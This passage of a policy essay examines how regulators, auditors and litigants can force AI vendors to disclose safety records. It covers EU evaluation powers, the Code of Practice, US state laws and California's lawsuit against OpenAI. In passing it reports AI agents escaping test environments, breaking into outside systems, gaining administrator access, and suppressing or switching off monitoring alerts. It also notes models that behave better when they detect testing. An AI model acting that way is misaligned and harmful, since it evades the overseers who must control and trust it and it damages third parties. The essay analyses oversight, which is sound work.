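The Commission can also make a vendor switch off any logging that would record the evaluation. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from powerful technologies, supports this because a vendor that watches the tests could adapt its model to them. But without the logs, the vendor would find it harder to notice an intruder using an evaluator's login. Under the rules, the Commission can demand this only as far as the evaluation needs it, and outside experts must maintain their own security. The rules don't require anyone else to keep the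 log, which would have met both concerns.

Uuk asked for two additions that the Commission didn't make. The first was a rule that evaluations last long enough for the model's complexity and risk, but under the final text the Commission decides how long each evaluation lasts. The second was an explicit right to test versions of the model without its safeguards, to show what the model could do if someone bypassed them. The final text requires access to all the elements of the model that the evaluation needs. That probably includes a version without safeguards if one exists, but it is less clear whether a vendor would have to make one.

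### Choosing the experts

When the Commission picks an outside expert, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any vendor, and whether the expert and the vendor have had a contract in at least the previous 12 months. Uuk compares this with stricter practice elsewhere in the EU. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who worked in the pharmaceutical industry within the past three years, and the European Food Safety Authority asks experts to declare their interests from the past five years. Both agencies publish the declarations.

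The draft didn't require AI experts to declare their interests. The final version does, but it doesn't require the Commission to publish the declarations. It also doesn't stop an expert from taking a job with the vendor afterwards.

Uuk's own proposal would reverse the usual priorities until August 2028. It would place no restrictions on experts' past ties, even if they came straight from an AI company, because so few other people have the skills. Experts could have no current ties to any vendor and would have to wait 12 months after an appointment before joining one. This seems a good compromise for a small field, because a future employer could reward an evaluator for a favorable report, while a past employer could do so only by rehiring her.

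A vendor may object to an expert's appointment but can't veto it. The Commission may end the appointment because of an objection only if the vendor proves beyond doubt that the expert doesn't qualify. OpenAI, by contrast, reviews and approves the Transluce staff who work on its premises.

### Who decides what stays secret?

Officials and appointed experts must keep what they learn confidential. The European Commission's *Recital 167* explains the principle behind this duty and lists trade secrets, intellectual property, and public and national security among the things to protect.

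But once the Commission has opened proceedings that could lead to a fine, the vendor no longer makes the final decision about what is confidential. The Commission can ask the vendor to justify each claim of secrecy, supply a version that clearly shows the redactions, and briefly describe what each one removes. If the vendor does not, the Commission may treat the material as non-confidential. It may also decide that the public interest in disclosure outweighs the vendor's interest in secrecy. The vendor then has a week to object, after which the Commission can set a publication date at least a week away.

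These terms are much better for readers than those of OpenAI's monitoring review, which allowed unexplained cuts. With a brief description of each redaction, readers could at least tell whether the missing paragraph concerned the model's design or a failure of its safeguards.

But the rules only govern how the Commission may disclose information, without requiring it to disclose any. Uuk criticised the draft for lacking rules on publishing evaluation results and recommended redacted summaries. The final version doesn't require these either. The Commission could find a serious flaw, persuade the vendor to fix it, and then close the file without the vendor's customers ever hearing about it.

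Keeping a flaw confidential until it is repaired can be reasonable, and vendors may answer more candidly if they don't expect their answers to be published. Neither reason justifies permanent silence. A short summary published after the repair would let customers judge how the vendor had behaved.

Businesses that build products on a vendor's model can complain to the AI Office about the vendor, but Uuk warns that the vendor could retaliate by charging them more or degrading their access. He asked the Commission to treat complainants' identities as confidential by default. The final rules protect confidential information in general but don't mention complainants' identities.

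### How the Commission has used its powers

OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission on the summer's incidents before the incidents became public, according to an official quoted in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The briefings took place before 2 August, when the Commission's enforcement powers began.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the European Commission's first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, independent outside evaluations, and how vendors monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des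 informations* (2026) says the Commission wouldn't name the recipients or their countries.

In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, spoke publicly about the requests on security and outside evaluation. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the AI Office contacted the two companies because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. This account is second-hand, but it fits the Commission's decision on 6 November to send both companies further questions about the incidents while it was still analysing their earlier replies.

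Virkkunen explained why in an interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission lacked an overall picture of how many there had been, which models were involved, and which took place in Europe. It had learned of some from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

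As of late November, the Commission doesn't appear to have evaluated any model under Article 92, appointed an outside expert to do so, or fined anyone for withholding information. Virkkunen said that requests always come first and that investigations could follow. Three months is a short time, and the vendors did reply. Whether any of them would hand over its weights remains untested.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act applies to the models that attacked outside organisations in the summer, which were in testing (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Some argue that it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened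 with Hugging Face.

If the official is right, the Commission can investigate a model's escape but may have little authority over the model before it escapes. That would leave out much of what embedded evaluators are supposed to examine. The gap is partial, because vendors must tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and must assess its risks. The hardest case is a model that the vendor never intends to release, and the first vendor to refuse a request about one will probably take the question to court.

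### The Code of Practice and outside evaluators

Vendors can show that they comply with the Act by following the EU's Code of Practice or by other means. Most of the relevant vendors, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed the Code. It gives outsiders access in two ways.

First, signatories commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model with systemic risk before release. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one.

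The second applies after release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most advanced versions of a model, including versions with minimal safeguards. Signatories must publish how they select evaluators and may not train on the evaluators' prompts or results without consent. They also may not retaliate, legally or technically, against those who test and publish in good faith. Evaluators must be free to publish within 30 business days unless a serious risk justifies a longer delay.

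This is close to the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues asked for, with a shorter embargo than the 90 days common in software security. But it protects the evaluators the vendor selected, so a hobbyist who finds a jailbreak from her own account may gain little.

The exception for equally safe models is sensible in principle, since not every small update needs a full outside evaluation. But the vendor makes the comparison, and its tests may miss a flaw. The exception for a failed search could also give vendors a way to avoid evaluation. Andrew Freedman, who runs a non-profit called Fathom, told NPR that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations, so a vendor that offers a week's access at a busy time may honestly find that none of them is free.

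The Act requires vendors of very capable models to evaluate their models and to test them by attacking them, but doesn't say that outsiders must do it. Virkkunen told reporters that the Act obliges these vendors to use outside experts, while NPR reported that the Act only recommends it. The commitment to use outsiders comes from the Code. A signatory that dropped it would have to convince the Commission that its own tests were enough, and the Commission considers commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

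The AI Office receives much more than the public does. Signatories must give it their full, unredacted safety framework within five business days of completing it. Before releasing a model, they must also send the office a report on it that includes the results of outside evaluations. The public gets only summaries, and only where publishing them would help reduce risks.

### Reports of exploited vulnerabilities

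A second EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, makes companies report certain flaws without waiting for a request. It covers *products with digital elements*, which are hardware and software that connect to a network or another device, from routers to phone apps. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that somebody is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had to send:

- an early warning within 24 hours;
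- a fuller notification within 72 hours;
- a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available.

The reports go through a single platform to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally passes them to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, so this law, unlike Microsoft's early-warning programme, gives customers a right to hear about some flaws.

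The law applies unevenly to AI products. It covers a vendor's phone app and probably the servers behind it, but it may not cover a chatbot that people use only through a website. An attack that makes an AI app send a user's files to a stranger seems to count as an exploited vulnerability, but a jailbreak that gets the same app to explain how to make a weapon may not. A vendor has to report a flaw only if a malicious actor has exploited it, so it need not report a flaw that it has found but nobody has exploited. It is unclear whether an AI agent that breaks into a system on its own initiative counts as a malicious actor.

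In October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the law, dozens of security specialists objected in an open letter. They warned that the reports would give government agencies a constantly updated store of unpatched flaws. They said foreign spies or criminals would want to steal it, and an agency might be tempted to use the flaws for its own surveillance.

The final law offers some protection. The national team can delay passing on a report for as long as strictly necessary for cybersecurity, for example during a coordinated disclosure. In the most sensitive cases, ENISA at first learns little more than that a report exists. The early reports also need to include only general information about the flaw, not a working attack.

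Because the duty covers only flaws that attackers are already using, the store should be much smaller than a list of everything vendors know. This answers part of the objection, since some attackers already know about these flaws. But a flaw known to one criminal group becomes more dangerous when ten others learn of it. Officials, not the manufacturer, have the final say on whether to delay, so how well the safeguard works will depend on how often they use it.

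### State laws and a federal bill

No American authority has powers like the Commission's over AI models in general. NPR reported around the end of September that no law required AI companies to undergo outside evaluations. The main exception is Illinois' SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the biggest companies that build the most advanced models, but only from 2028.

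An annual audit would prevent a vendor from refusing to be examined. What else it achieves depends on what the auditor is allowed to see. An auditor who reads the vendor's policies and interviews a few managers reaches roughly the first of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels. She would probably need at least the second to notice that the vendor had withheld a result.

SB 813, a California bill, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers, as proposed in 2025. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm done by their models. Fathom has promoted laws of this kind and calls the certifying bodies independent verification organisations.

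The design gives vendors a commercial reason to invite auditors, which may work faster than forcing them to. It also gives vendors a reason to prefer the most lenient certifier, and would make it harder for injured people to sue. Since lawsuits can force vendors to disclose internal records, a weak certificate could leave the public knowing less than before.

The 2025 version of AB 1405, also a California bill, would have made auditors enrol with the state before performing audits that another law requires, and would have let people report auditors' misconduct. The audited company would have received a report of the results, but the bill would not have required any company to undergo an audit or given the public a right to read one. It would have made it easier to find out who the auditors were and whether anyone had complained about them.

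New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish their plans for managing severe risks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. New York can punish a vendor that conceals an incident, but the law doesn't require an independent audit, so nobody outside the company routinely checks whether its staff follow the published plan.

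The FRONTIER Act was still a federal bill, so it gave nobody a right to a vendor's records. Like the federal whistleblower bill, it lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

### The White House Accord

In the absence of a federal law, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. NPR reports that they agreed to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

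The Accord is voluntary. It sets no minimum for what the auditor may see or how long the review lasts, and it doesn't specify who reads the result. A company could keep its promise by hiring a consultant for two weeks to read its policies.

The Accord may still have had some effect, since OpenAI linked its November agreements with evaluators to it, according to ITPro. Those agreements go well beyond the Accord's minimum.

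A public promise can also have unintended legal consequences. Under American consumer law, a company that misleads the public about its own conduct may face legal action. The Accord's wording is so general that a prosecutor would struggle to prove a company had broken it. More specific safety claims carry more legal risk, as OpenAI found out in November.

### Records obtained through a lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta said the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested dangerous models without proper oversight in an environment with exploitable weaknesses.

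The state claims that OpenAI broke California's unfair competition law, partly by making misleading statements about how safely it develops and tests its models. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a *public nuisance*, a legal term for conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people.

Before filing a lawsuit of this kind, a state can formally demand documents or answers from a vendor through an *investigative subpoena*. After suing, it can use *discovery*, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence and its witnesses must answer questions under oath. If the case reaches trial, much of that evidence becomes public.

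The first stage has already produced information. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in October. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also describes agents that obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and others that gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

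The 80 incidents are cases that OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. In a statement quoted in AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could suggest that the others were comparable. A complaint is one side's selection of the evidence, and no court has ruled on any of it. Still, the public now has a count that the outside investigation in August could not have produced, because its agreed scope covered a single attack.

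Through discovery, a state's lawyers could get evidence that OpenAI's embedded evaluators can't. They can ask the court to order OpenAI to produce relevant internal messages, and they can question managers whom the company would rather keep away from outsiders. They may seek the warnings that employees reportedly gave before the attack, because those warnings bear directly on whether it was foreseeable.

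Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the complaint's claim that the full extent of the violations is unknown "due to OpenAI's lack of transparency and misrepresentations". OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort, including detailed technical and independent reports. He said the suit singled out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

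Pusateri has a point about incentives. OpenAI published more about its incident than it had to, and some of its disclosures now appear in the complaint against it. Bonta cites the company's October report that agents it used internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Another vendor's lawyers could conclude that it is safer to publish less, or even to investigate less, since records that don't exist can't be subpoenaed. But if companies escaped liability for whatever they disclosed, they could excuse any failure by publishing a blog post about it. A court could reasonably give a lighter penalty to a company that reported its own failures promptly.

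The financial penalties may not worry OpenAI much. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, but it might count misleading statements to many customers separately, which would make the sum far larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants the court to order changes to the company's practices. Such an order could require OpenAI to accept regular outside inspections.

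Litigation has serious limits as a way to learn about flaws. It usually starts after the harm, takes years, and gives access only to records relevant to the claims. Courts often let companies mark documents as confidential during discovery, and a settlement can end the case before a trial makes them public. California may therefore learn a great deal that it cannot share with other vendors or OpenAI's customers.

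Other states are using the same route. The Associated Press counts at least eight that had already sued OpenAI over harm they say its chatbot did to users. ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says* reports that New York and Colorado are helping to lead a joint investigation, and that Florida's suit accuses OpenAI of disregarding safety warnings from experts inside and outside the company. Florida will need the internal warnings to prove that.

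### What compulsion changes

The engineer in the previous section knew of a poor test result for her company's monitoring system that the company had kept from its evaluator. The table shows how far each legal route would help an outsider obtain that result if she said nothing.

| Route | Would it reach the result? | Who would see it first |
|---|---|---|
| Information request under the EU's AI Act | Yes, if the Commission asks about such tests and the Act covers the model | The Commission |
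| Cyber Resilience Act | No, unless an attacker exploits the weakness in a covered product | A national cybersecurity team and ENISA |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably not, because a bad test result is not an incident | The state |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Perhaps, from 2028, if the auditor examines the monitoring tests | The auditor |
| White House Accord | Only if the vendor agrees to show it | The auditor whom the vendor hired |
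| State subpoena or discovery | Yes, if it is relevant to the investigation or claim | The state's lawyers |

The routes that would work all make it risky for the vendor to refuse, which strengthens the evaluator's bargaining position. SecureBio agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release but got four, NPR reports. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to the AEF-1 standard. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that evaluators accept such terms because the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator whom the Commission appoints doesn't need the vendor's goodwill to be invited back.

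A regulator with the right to demand records still has to know what to ask for. The Commission had the power to question OpenAI and Anthropic from 2 August, yet it heard of some incidents from journalists. A broad request, such as one for every test of a monitoring system in the past year, helps, but it produces more material than a small office can read, as METR and Redwood found with 1,300 transcripts. A vendor also can't disclose a problem it hasn't noticed. Anthropic took three months to find its earliest intrusion in its own logs.

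Forcing companies to answer questions doesn't supply people who can interpret the answers either. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who has worked on nuclear systems and AI evaluations, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise has probably had some contact with the companies. If Illinois' audits, the Commission's evaluations and the reviews under the Accord all draw on the same few dozen organisations, each may get less attention than intended. Legal orders also can't stop some models from behaving better when they detect that they are being tested.

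The people who use a vendor's products gain least from these laws, because the authorities don't share most of what they receive. Legislators could help users without exposing trade secrets or working attacks by requiring an authority to publish a short notice once a vendor has repaired a serious flaw, or after a fixed period if it hasn't. The notice would include the nature of the flaw, the products affected and the date the vendor first knew of it.
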